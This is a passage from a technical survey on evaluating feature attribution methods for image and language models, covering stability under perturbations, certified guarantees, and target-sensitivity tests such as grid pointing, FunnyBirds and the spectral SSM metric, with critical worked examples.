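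High dimension also makes the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity nearly redundant. Uniform noise of up to ±0.1 on such an image almost always has a length close to 22.4, so dividing by the length of the perturbation amounts to dividing by a constant. In the ResNet101 results of Myana and colleagues, the Lipschitz estimate equals max-sensitivity divided by 22.4, up to rounding, for all six methods they tested. Agreement between the two measures is therefore no additional evidence when both are computed from the same random noise. Sampling also misses the steep local changes that the Lipschitz ratio is supposed to detect, because no random draw lands close to the original image.

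Another way to measure stability is to search for the perturbation that changes the map most. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that imperceptible perturbations can drastically alter gradient-based maps without changing the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues traced this instability to the curvature of the network's function, meaning how quickly its gradient changes with the input.

Myana and colleagues ran a search of this kind alongside random sampling. Starting from three random points per image, they took 100 steps in the direction that lowers the cosine similarity between the new map and the original, with a penalty for getting close to a different prediction. Each step requires differentiating a map that is already made of gradients, and in a ReLU network these second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. They therefore followed Dombrowski and colleagues in replacing each ReLU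 with a smooth approximation during the search, then measured the result on the original network. If a perturbation still changed the predicted class, they shrank it until it no longer did.

On ResNet101, integrated gradients had a max-sensitivity of 0.69 with 50 random draws and 2.04 with the search. Across six networks, the search value was 1.8 to 3.7 times the sampling value, though the comparison may not be exact because the search figures are medians over images. Even so, the ranking of the networks changed, and integrated gradients looked least stable on MobileNetV4 under sampling but on ResNet101 under search.

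A search also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case change, since it may miss the worst perturbation. This one maximised the change in cosine similarity, but the reported results use Euclidean distance. It also works only for maps that are differentiable functions of the input. The experiment therefore excluded Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that selects pixels by discrete rules, because its map can change discontinuously. If a gradient-based search finds little change, the method may be stable, or its map may be hard to differentiate.

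### Certified guarantees

A certificate gives an upper bound on instability by proving that no perturbation within some radius can change a specified property of the map. Most certificates for attribution maps rely on randomised smoothing, which averages over many noisy copies of the input. This average cannot change much when the change in the input is small compared with the noise. Levine and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to guarantee a minimum overlap between the top pixels of two maps from a variant of SmoothGrad.

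Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They reduce each map to two groups, the top $K$ per cent of pixels and the rest, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the input many times. If a pixel falls in the same group with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, they assign it to that group. The assignment then holds for every input within a Euclidean distance of

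$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. They abstain on all other pixels, and the share of certified pixels serves as a stability score. Because they estimate the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty. The procedure treats the attribution method as a black box, so it works for any method.

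The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. For example, with $s = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$, which limits the length of the entire perturbation, is about 0.10. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The random noise in the tests of Myana and colleagues was over 200 times as long. The certificate also applies to the smoothed two-group map, not to the original scores, and every pixel of a constant map would be certified.

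Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) certify a different property, also called "stability", in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They mask all but the highest-scoring features and ask whether the model's prediction stays the same when some of the masked features are restored. In their example, a network labels an image "goldfish" when given only the top quarter of the features, but switches to "axolotl" when one more patch is unmasked. They compare predictions on masked versions of a single input and never compare two attribution maps, so their guarantee does not imply stability in the sense used here.

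Their method, multiplicative smoothing, replaces the classifier with an average over random masks that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$. The averaged classifier cannot react strongly to any one feature. If the two most probable classes have probabilities $g_A$ and $g_B$ when only the selected features are visible, the prediction survives the return of up to

$$\frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

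features. The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so keeping a quarter of the features can never certify more than two additional ones. To certify four, the model must make its predictions from an eighth of the features at a time, which is likely to reduce its accuracy.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise such certificates for needing heavily smoothed classifiers and often giving conservative guarantees. They replace the strict requirement with a probabilistic one, "soft stability", which they estimate by sampling for any model and attribution method. Their method does not require smoothing, but they find that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability. A high probability of stability does not rule out rare failures, which matters if someone is looking for them.

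### An unstable model or an unstable explanation

The gradient map of $\max(0, x - 1)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, $x = 1$. Both values are correct, because the output is constant below the kink and increases with $x$ above it. A stability measure that penalises this jump therefore penalises the method for a property of the function.

Deep networks contain many such places, and they can occur even where the prediction stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on points arranged in circles and perturbed its inputs without changing the predicted class. Some perturbed points still had internal representations far from the original point's and close to those of the other class. They therefore argue for dividing by the change in representation, because an explanation should be allowed to change when the model reaches the same answer in a different way.

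Kiourti and colleagues tested whether existing measures confuse the two sources of instability. They trained two networks on each of three image data sets, one properly and one for only an epoch or two. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the networks reached accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. They ranked attribution methods by a version of max-sensitivity that uses nearby training images as the perturbed inputs. Integrated gradients came last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the poorly trained one. On chest X-rays, Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to last. The attribution formulas were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the networks.

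They addressed this by comparing an image only with images that the model treats similarly. For each image, they trained a generative network to produce lookalikes with the same predicted class and a similar logit for that class, and they averaged the distances between the maps. This measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks.

That consistency is weaker support than it appears. The measure uses raw distances, so methods with large scores could rank as unstable on every network simply because their scores are large. The condition on the logit is also loose, since in the examples it can differ by up to 5. If the other logits stay the same, a difference that large changes the odds of the class by a factor of almost 150.

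How stable a map should be may also depend on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and to a different extent in each image. If someone is debugging the model, the map should include the noise, even though this makes it unstable. For someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon being modelled, they argue that the map should concentrate on the features the model uses consistently, and may need to be more stable than the model itself. I would add that such a map is no longer a full account of what the model did.

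A practical compromise is to report the change in the model's output alongside the change in the map. Yeh and colleagues show that if a map is much more sensitive to the input than the model is, the map's infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. A large change in the map is therefore most suspicious where the model's response to substantial perturbations hardly varies.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

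In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) built a benchmark based on the prediction filter. They used it to test integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and LIME on four networks and about 70,000 images from three data sets. GradientSHAP is a randomised variant of integrated gradients, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

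Instead of small noise alone, they used changes that cameras and software might produce: a rotation by 15 degrees, a horizontal shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and strong JPEG compression. They kept only pairs with the same predicted class and compared the maps by SSIM, by rank correlation, and by the overlap of the 100 highest scores, measured as the share of their union. These are their averages for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs:

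| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The rescaling maps correlations from −1 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 1, so two unrelated maps score 0.5. The score of 0.603 for integrated gradients corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. Its top-100 overlap of 0.060 means only about 11 of the 100 highest scores stayed in the top 100. The mean of 0.457 makes the maps look more similar than they were.

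Without the filter, most comparisons would have involved two different predictions. On average, the prediction stayed the same in 34.5% of cases under noise and 30.9% under rotation, but in only 1.0% under compression, 0.8% under the brightness change and 0.1% under the shift. Agarwal and colleagues had already required an unchanged class before the benchmark did, but reporting the share of pairs that meet this requirement is a useful addition. With so few pairs left, the remaining images may be unusually easy ones.

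The survival rates are surprisingly low, partly because of the set-up. The networks kept their ImageNet output layers for CIFAR-10, whose images were enlarged sevenfold. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the networks were given a new output layer but no fine-tuning, so the predictions there apparently came from untrained weights. Some of the published figures also conflict. The average survival rate for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest rates listed for the five perturbations average only about 41%. Grad-CAM's ImageNet mean is 0.722, although the lowest score reported for any single network is 0.790.

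Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes destabilise maps more than changes in brightness or noise do, with a mean score of 0.497 for geometric changes and 0.557 for the others. So few shifted images remained that this mainly compares rotation with noise. More importantly, the researchers did not rotate the maps back before comparing them. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a perfect map should move with it, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison would count that movement as instability.

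This problem probably also helps Grad-CAM, which ranked first on every combination of data set and network. On the convolutional networks, its maps start as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A shift of 20 pixels is less than one cell, so a blurred map still overlaps with itself after the shift, while a finely detailed map does not. The authors suggest that the coarse grid absorbs local changes. Realigning the maps would show how much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from this overlap. Until someone does that, the benchmark is better evidence that filtering matters than that its ranking of methods is right.

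### Variation between runs

Methods that use random numbers can also give different explanations from one run to the next, even when the input stays the same. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measured this variation for LIME, SHAP and DiCE in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution across combinations of the other features, and DiCE generates altered inputs that change the prediction. They ran each method 50 times per instance, without perturbing the input, on 50 instances from each of four tabular data sets.

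The 50 runs give a distribution of scores for each feature. The distance between two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area they cover, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distances from one another all reach a chosen threshold of 0.9. A user can then trust the order of the first $k$ features and treat the rest as uncertain.

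For a random forest, SHAP had a $k$ at least as high as LIME's on every instance in two data sets, and on 96% and 74% of instances in the other two. In the first two, SHAP returned practically the same scores in every run because it had enough samples. The result therefore partly reflects the computing budget, and more samples would reduce the variation of the other methods too. Conti and colleagues point out that a method that always returned the same wrong scores would be perfectly $k$-stable, while a faithful one could do badly because two features are about equally important.

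Random variation can also distort a test of stability under input changes. Suppose SmoothGrad averages the gradient of $\max(0, x - 1)$ over 50 noisy copies of the input $x = 1$. Each copy has a gradient of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the difference between two runs on the same input has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the smoothing width is also 0.1, moving the input to 1.01 changes the exact SmoothGrad score by only 0.04. A test that draws fresh noise for each input would therefore mostly measure sampling noise, and taking the maximum over many perturbations would increase the distortion.

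Using the same noise for the original and the perturbed input removes most of the random difference, leaving an expected change of 0.04 in this example. Measuring the distance between two independent runs on the unperturbed input shows how much the explanation changes from noise alone, and only a larger change is evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

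## Measuring sensitivity to the target

A test of target sensitivity compares the maps computed for two or more targets on the same input. The simplest approach measures how much the maps differ. This works on any image because it doesn't require knowing the correct maps. A more demanding approach uses images in which the evidence for each class has a known position, and checks whether the map moves to the new target's evidence when the target changes. Such images take effort to build, but they make it possible to tell a correct change from a random one.

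### Measuring the difference between two maps

A difference test has four steps:

1. Choose a target, normally the class that the model predicts, and a contrast class.
2. Compute both maps with the same settings, including the same random noise if the method uses any.
3. Measure how similar the two maps are.
4. Repeat this on many images and report the spread as well as the average.

The result depends heavily on the contrast class. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, compared the most likely class with the least likely one. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two maps for two networks and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and PASCAL VOC. For the same methods, they also measured max-sensitivity on 50 images. These are their averages for six methods:

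| Method | Correlation between the two classes | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.116 |
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.10 | 0.014 |
| RISE | −0.24 | 0.002 |

Occlusion covers the image one patch at a time and records how far the output drops. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the model's output for the masked image.

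Guided Backpropagation is four times as stable as the gradient by this measure, but it hardly responds to the target, so its stability is like that of an edge detector. For one photograph, its maps for "cat", the most likely class, and "bed", the least likely, were almost identical.

The least likely class usually has little in common with the image, so this contrast is an easy test. A method that fails it will probably fail any other contrast, which makes the test useful for rejecting methods. Passing is only weak evidence of target sensitivity, and Li and colleagues describe a low correlation as necessary but not sufficient.

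They also treat values below zero as good, which is less convincing. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, some negative correlation is automatic, because covering the cat lowers the probability of "cat" and raises the others. Zero is not the correct value in general either. In the linear model of the first section, the two correct gradient maps have a cosine similarity of 0.14.

The random-logit test compares the map for the true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. It is best known for the finding that several LRP rules give nearly the same map for both. The difficulty of the comparison depends on which class is drawn. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so for a photograph of a dog, the random class is another breed about one time in eight. Otherwise it is something quite different, such as a teapot. An average over random classes therefore mixes a few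 hard comparisons with many easy ones, and it helps to report the two groups separately. Random classes don't depend on the model's ranking, so one can use the same pairs to compare several networks.

The hardest contrast is between the model's top two predictions. It is also the closest to what a user is likely to ask, such as why the model chose "husky" over "malamute", but its results are the most difficult to interpret because the two classes often share much of their evidence.

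### First against second prediction

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this contrast on methods from the Grad-CAM family. For each network, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. They measured overlap as the share of the highest-scoring 5% of pixels that the two maps had in common. A method passed if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that its median overlap was below 50%.

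The threshold is lenient because a method can pass with nearly ten times the overlap expected between unrelated maps. The top 5% of a 224 by 224 map contains about 2,509 pixels, and two unrelated maps would share about 125 of them. A small p-value also indicates only that the median overlap is below half, and does not measure how far below half it is.

The table shows which methods passed on networks trained on ImageNet. The last column repeats the DenseNet test with maps from a different layer.

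| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DenseNet looks like the most favourable architecture, but this depends on the layer. Williamson and colleagues retrained it five times on CIFAR-100 and found that every method still passed, which they took as evidence that the architecture is responsible. They suggest that its last convolution is sparse and selective, with fewer than 20 active channels per class, compared with several hundred in the other networks.

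A simpler explanation is that this layer has only 32 channels. In a DenseNet, each layer adds a few channels to those from earlier layers, and this version's classifier receives 1,920. A map from the last convolution may well differ between classes, but it covers less than 2% of the channels used to compute the logit. The final normalisation layer includes all 1,920 channels, and four of the six methods fail there.

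A method can fail the overlap test, by producing similar maps for different classes, even when it is working correctly. In a ResNet, the class logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's averaged channels. Grad-CAM adds up the same channels with the same weights, then sets negative values to zero. If two dog breeds have similar weights, their Grad-CAM maps should be similar. The overlap test cannot distinguish this case from one in which the method ignores the target.

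Some passes are doubtful too. Score-CAM passed on ResNet, but Williamson and colleagues report that its maps for that model were often missing or looked identical for both classes. An empty map has no meaningful top 5%, so its overlap with another map could be low by accident.

CASE, the method that they propose, passed everywhere. It takes the gradient for the target at a late layer and removes the component that points along the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with it:

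$$g' = g - (g \cdot e)\, e ,$$

where $g$ is the target's gradient and $e$ is the average gradient scaled to length 1.

This step nearly guarantees a good result on the overlap test. Suppose that two classes are each other's only contrast class and their gradients have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The projected gradients then have a cosine similarity of exactly $-\rho$, so two nearly identical gradients with a similarity of 0.98 become nearly opposite, at −0.98. Using three contrast classes weakens the effect, but the test still measures what CASE was designed to reduce.

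In a separate, more informative check, Williamson and colleagues blanked out each method's top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the model's confidence. CASE did about as well as the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet. On VGG it did worse, with an average fall of 0.132, against 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. The pixels that distinguish a class from other classes are not necessarily those the prediction depends on most.

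### Image grids

A grid test builds an image in which the position of each class is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, describe the procedure, which they call the grid pointing game:

1. Select images that the model classifies correctly with a confidence of at least 99%.
2. Arrange four of them, from four different classes, in a 2 by 2 grid.
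3. Compute a map of the whole grid for one of the classes.
4. Measure the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell.

If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the score at pixel $p$, the result for cell $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)} .$$

A perfect map scores 1. A uniform map scores ¼, or $1/n^2$ for a grid of $n$ by $n$ images.

If we explain all four classes in turn, a map that is the same for every target has shares that add up to 1, so its average score on this test is exactly ¼ wherever it points. An edge detector therefore cannot do better than chance. Random noise also scores about ¼, although it would do very well on a difference test.

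Rao and colleagues tested attribution methods on VGG19 and ResNet-152. When they computed the maps at the input, integrated gradients and gradient times input scored close to chance, and Grad-CAM also did poorly. At the last convolutional layer, the only place researchers normally apply Grad-CAM, the other two methods did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of the apparent difference between methods therefore comes from the layer, so a fair comparison has to compute all the maps at the same one.

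LRP did well at every layer when its rule ignored negative contributions, but it did poorly at the input when it used the γ-rule with γ values up to 0.01. Rao and colleagues think that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs assigned near the output, which are already well localised.

A map can depend on the target and still have a grid score near chance. Suppose the target's cell contains positive attributions totalling 110 and negative attributions totalling −90, while each of the three other cells contains 100 and −110. The net attribution is +20 in the target's cell and −10 in each of the others, which is the correct pattern. But the grid score counts only positive attributions, so it is 110/410, or 0.27.

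Rao and colleagues found evidence of this in real maps. They blurred integrated-gradients maps so neighbouring positive and negative scores cancelled. On VGG19, a wide blur raised the grid score above Grad-CAM's at the last layer. Blurring gradient times input worked on VGG19 but not on networks with batch normalisation, a layer that recentres activations around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that this recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions.

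Evidence for a class can also lie outside that class's cell in the grid. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, for example, the features of one can raise the logit of the other, and a faithful map will then highlight both. To rule this out, Rao and colleagues built a version called DiFull, in which each cell has its own classification head and no connection to the other cells. They also used the same class in two opposite corners.

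Integrated gradients and gradient times input now scored almost perfectly, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one of them could affect the output. It averages the gradient over the whole layer before weighting the channels, which discards the information about which location mattered. DiFull thus exposes a definite error that the ordinary grid does not, but it can't show whether the scores within the correct cell are right.

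Both versions use classes that the model separates easily, and a grid of four photographs doesn't look like a normal training image. So a good grid score is weak evidence about fine distinctions, such as those between breeds.

### The FunnyBirds protocol

The FunnyBirds data set allows a finer test, because researchers can remove individual parts of an object and see how the model's output changes. Hesse and colleagues generated 50 classes of birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They trained the networks on birds with missing parts as well, so that removing a part would not produce a kind of image absent from the training data.

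For each of 500 test images, the protocol selects two classes other than the true one. Class 1 shares exactly two parts with the bird in the image, and class 2 shares exactly two different parts. Call these pairs of parts A and B. Let $A_n(c)$ be the sum of the scores over the A parts in the map for class $c$ on image $n$, and define $B_n(c)$ in the same way. The target-sensitivity score is

$$\mathrm{TS} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \big[A_n(1) > A_n(2)\big] + \big[B_n(2) > B_n(1)\big] \Big),$$

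where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The A parts should matter more in the map for class 1, and the B parts more in the map for class 2.

A model might not use the parts in this way, and an attribution method should not score lower for showing that. Hesse and colleagues therefore keep an image only if removing the A parts lowers the output for class 1 more than removing the B parts does, and the reverse holds for class 2.

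Their supplement gives these scores:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.95 |

Chefer LRP is a relevance method for transformers that also uses attention weights. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest score, 0.99. ProtoPNet, which explains its predictions by comparing patches with stored examples, scored 0.46. The zeros in the supplement for LIME and for Rollout, a method that traces attention through a transformer, mean that the score could not be computed. Rollout has no way to specify a target, so it produces the same map for every class.

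Small differences in the table are not meaningful. When Hesse and colleagues trained the networks a second time, the score of gradient times input changed by 0.07 on VGG16 and 0.06 on the vision transformer, and the score of integrated gradients changed by at most 0.04. The lead of integrated gradients over gradient times input is much larger than these changes, but integrated gradients is effectively tied with Grad-CAM on VGG16.

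Integrated gradients does far better on FunnyBirds than on image grids. This is probably partly because FunnyBirds adds up positive and negative scores over each whole bird part, which cancels noise much as blurring a map does. The birds are also much simpler than photographs.

Hesse and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad. Their protocol remains in use. *ConEx* (2026), which proposes a way to explain images through concepts, applies it with the same formula.

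### What a perfect FunnyBirds score can hide

Suppose that a method gives these scores to the two pairs of parts:

| | A parts | B parts |
|---|---|---|
| Map for class 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Map for class 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The A parts score higher for class 1 than for class 2 (0.6 against 0.5), and the B parts score higher for class 2 than for class 1 (0.4 against 0.3). Both brackets equal 1, so the method gets the maximum score. But the two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the A parts score highest in both, so a test based on top-scoring features would show complete overlap.

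The map for class 2 also ranks the parts in the wrong order. The image passed the filter, so removing the B parts must have hurt class 2 more than removing the A parts did, yet the map gives A 0.5 and B 0.4. The protocol misses this error because it compares the same parts across two maps, not different parts within one map. Comparing parts within a map would be easy to add, and this method would fail that test for class 2.

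The filter can also let through images on which a faithful method loses marks. Suppose that removing parts lowers the logits by these amounts:

| | Remove A | Remove B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop for class 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Drop for class 2 | 6 | 7 |

The image passes, since 5 is greater than 4 and 7 is greater than 6. But a method that reported these four numbers exactly would score only 0.5, because the A parts matter more to class 2 than to class 1. Such cases are probably rare in accurate networks, where the A parts should count against class 2.

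Finally, a score near 0.5 is ambiguous. Random maps score about 0.5, because each inequality is as likely to hold as not. Identical maps score 0, because neither inequality holds. But if the maps differ only by a constant factor and all attributions are positive, exactly one inequality holds, so the score is 0.5. A method that gives features the same relative importance for every class can therefore score 0 or 0.5, depending on whether the magnitude of its maps varies with the class. Grad-CAM's 0.48 on the vision transformer could mean that its maps were noisy or that they hardly changed except in magnitude.

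### A noise floor for difference tests

Real attribution maps contain a lot of noise, which difference tests reward, so the distance between the maps for two targets is hard to interpret alone. One should compare it with the distance between maps for the same target on two nearly identical inputs:

$$D_{\text{target}} = \|R^c(x) - R^k(x)\|, \qquad D_{\text{input}} = \|R^c(x + \delta) - R^c(x)\| .$$

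Target sensitivity can be measured by comparing how much the map changes when the target is switched with how much it changes when the input is perturbed by $\delta$. Both distances must use the same scaling and distance measure, and $\delta$ should be too small to meaningfully affect the model's output. If the two distances are about equal, switching the target changes the map no more than an irrelevant change to the input does.

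A simple model shows how to correct for the noise. Suppose that each map is the sum of a steady part $m_c$, which stays the same for all nearby inputs, and a fluctuation with mean squared length $v$. If the fluctuations are independent between inputs and between classes, then on average

$$D_{\text{target}}^2 = \|m_c - m_k\|^2 + 2v, \qquad D_{\text{input}}^2 = 2v .$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the squared distance between the steady parts.

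Suppose one method has a target distance of 1.2 and an input distance of 1.1, while another has 0.5 and 0.1. A plain difference test would rank the first method far ahead. After the correction, the distances are 0.48 and 0.49, so the methods respond to the target about equally. But the first method's response is small compared with its noise, so a user looking at a single pair of maps could not rely on it.

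Maps for two classes share some of their fluctuations because they pass through the same lower layers. These shared fluctuations cancel when one map is subtracted from the other, so the correction, which assumes independence, removes too much and underestimates target sensitivity. A second check is to compute the difference map $R^c - R^k$ on several nearby inputs. If the difference is real, it should look similar each time.

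The noise floor varies between methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the average change in the map under small input perturbations was 1.07 for the gradient, 0.97 to 0.98 for LRP with the ε-rule, about 0.6 for SmoothGrad, and 0.49 and 0.58 for two versions of LRP with the γ-rule. A given distance between the maps for two targets is therefore stronger evidence of target sensitivity for SmoothGrad or the γ-rule than for the plain gradient.

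Few published tests allow a comparison of target sensitivity with stability. Li and colleagues measured both, but one as a correlation and the other as a distance. Williamson and colleagues measured the overlap between maps for different classes, but not between maps for the same class on slightly altered images. If that second overlap were also around 45%, a 45% overlap between classes would not show that the maps depend on the target.

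### Images with a single object

When an image contains one object, an attribution method can highlight it without using the target. Any map that follows the object's outline will look like a good explanation of the predicted class, and it can also pass checks of whether the map falls on the labelled object.

Li and colleagues tested how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box around an object of the target class. Guided Backpropagation barely responds to the target, yet it succeeded 55% of the time, about as often as integrated gradients (56%) and the gradient (54%).

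Single-object images cause the opposite problem in difference tests. If the image shows only a husky, the evidence for "malamute" is in the same animal, and a correct method may give similar maps for both classes. Images with two clearly separate objects avoid both problems, as long as one explains each object in turn.

### Transformers and language models

Vision transformers need their own tests, since many of the results above come from convolutional networks. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) reports that pixel-level maps of transformers often contain grid-like patterns caused by how the network cuts the image into patches. These patterns vary little between inputs. If they also appear for every target, they will make maps for different classes look more alike, and removing them could raise target sensitivity as well as stability.

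Another approach is to keep only the patches that a map ranks highest and see which class the model then predicts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tries this on a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which the vision transformer's logits were close: 8.14 for "basenji" and 7.59 for "Siamese cat". The researchers replaced the remaining patches with parts of an image that favoured neither class. Keeping the top 2% of patches, about four out of 196, was enough to make "basenji" the prediction.

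This directly tests whether the map highlights evidence for the right class. But it covers only one image, and the method learns its scores by optimising much the same measure. A fuller test would also generate a map for "Siamese cat" and check that the prediction switches.

In a language model, the target is usually the logit of the next token, a word or part of a word. A random contrast is even less informative here than in ImageNet, because most of the vocabulary makes no sense at a given point in a text. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) therefore uses a meaningful contrast to examine a model's mistakes. The target is the wrong token that the model ranked first, and the contrast is the highest-ranked token in the model's top ten that would plausibly have led to a better answer. If there is none, the researchers look in the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and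 as a last resort they choose one by hand.

The attribution then explains why the model preferred one token to the other, in effect by explaining the difference between their logits. The choice of contrast helps define what is being explained, so it needs to be reported with the map, especially when someone chose it by hand.

Language models also make it harder to hold the input fixed, because they predict each token from both the prompt and the text they have already generated. If one compares explanations of two different answers, the generated text may differ as well as the target. A clean test keeps the prompt and the generated text the same and changes only which next token is explained.

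*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against a related mistake, the "self-attribution fallacy" of treating scores on generated tokens as if they explained the prompt's influence. It argues that different attribution questions need different evaluations. For target sensitivity, this means stating which tokens count as input before comparing maps.

A language-model counterpart to the image grid would be a prompt with separate evidence for two possible continuations. For instance, one sentence could support "Paris" and another "Rome", without the prompt settling which is right. Switching the target from "Paris" to "Rome" should then move the attribution from the first sentence to the second. As in FunnyBirds, one would first have to confirm that the model uses each sentence by deleting it.

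## Measuring both criteria from one attribution matrix

The tests described so far measure stability and target sensitivity separately, and a stability test needs the maps for at least two inputs. Maeß and colleagues instead derive a measure of each from the maps for all outputs at a single input. They multiply the two measures to get an overall score, the stability-sensitivity metric (SSM).

### The redistribution matrix

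To build the matrix, compute a map for every output and divide each map by the sum of its scores:

$$Q_{ic} = \frac{R^c_i(x)}{\sum_{k} R^c_k(x)} .$$

This redistribution matrix $Q$ has one row per feature and one column per output, and every column sums to 1. If no score is negative, the entry in row $i$ and column $c$ is the share of output $c$ that the method assigns to feature $i$.

In the linear model of the first section, at the input (2, 1), the gradient-times-input maps were (6, −1) for A and (2, 2) for B, with sums of 5 and 4. The matrix is therefore

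$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.5 \\ -0.2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $Q$ by a vector $y$, which has one number per output, gives an attribution map. With $y = (5, 0)$, this is the map for A, (6, −1). With $y = (5, -4)$, it is the map for A minus the map for B, (4, −3). $Q$ can therefore give an attribution map for any weighted combination of the outputs. Maeß and colleagues study how much multiplying by $Q$ stretches or shrinks $y$.

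### Singular values

A matrix usually stretches some vectors more than others. If we multiply a 2 by 2 matrix by every vector of length 1, the results form an ellipse. Its half-axes have lengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2$, which are the singular values of the matrix. The first, $\sigma_1$, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If both columns point in the same direction, the ellipse flattens to a line segment and $\sigma_2$ is zero.

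Larger matrices work the same way. A redistribution matrix with $d$ features and $C$ outputs has $\min(d, C)$ singular values, or 1,000 for a standard ImageNet classifier.

### Spectral stability, sensitivity and the SSM

The first measure, spectral stability, is $1/\sigma_1$, where $\sigma_1$ limits how long a map $Qy$ can be relative to $y$. Maeß and colleagues, who proposed the measure, argue that a map should contain only what it needs to support the output, and they take a short map as a sign of smoothness. When the sum of a map is fixed, a longer map has either scores concentrated on a few features or large positive and negative scores that cancel. Such cancellation is typical of noisy gradient maps.

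The second measure uses the other singular values. If all of them except $\sigma_1$ were zero, the maps for any two outputs would be the same up to scale. To measure sensitivity, Maeß and colleagues therefore take the root of the summed squares of all the singular values. The product of the two measures is

$$\mathrm{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1} \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} .$$

Three small matrices show how it behaves:

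| Column for A | Column for B | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Spectral stability | Sensitivity term | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| (2.9, −1.9) | (−1.9, 2.9) | 4.8 | 1 | 0.21 | 4.90 | 1.02 |

The first method gives both classes the same map. The second attributes each class mostly to its own feature and has the highest SSM. The third also distinguishes the classes, but its large scores of opposite sign give it low spectral stability and an SSM close to the uninformative first method's.

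### Splitting a map into spectral parts

The singular values also provide a way to split a map. Any matrix can be written as

$$Q = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top},$$

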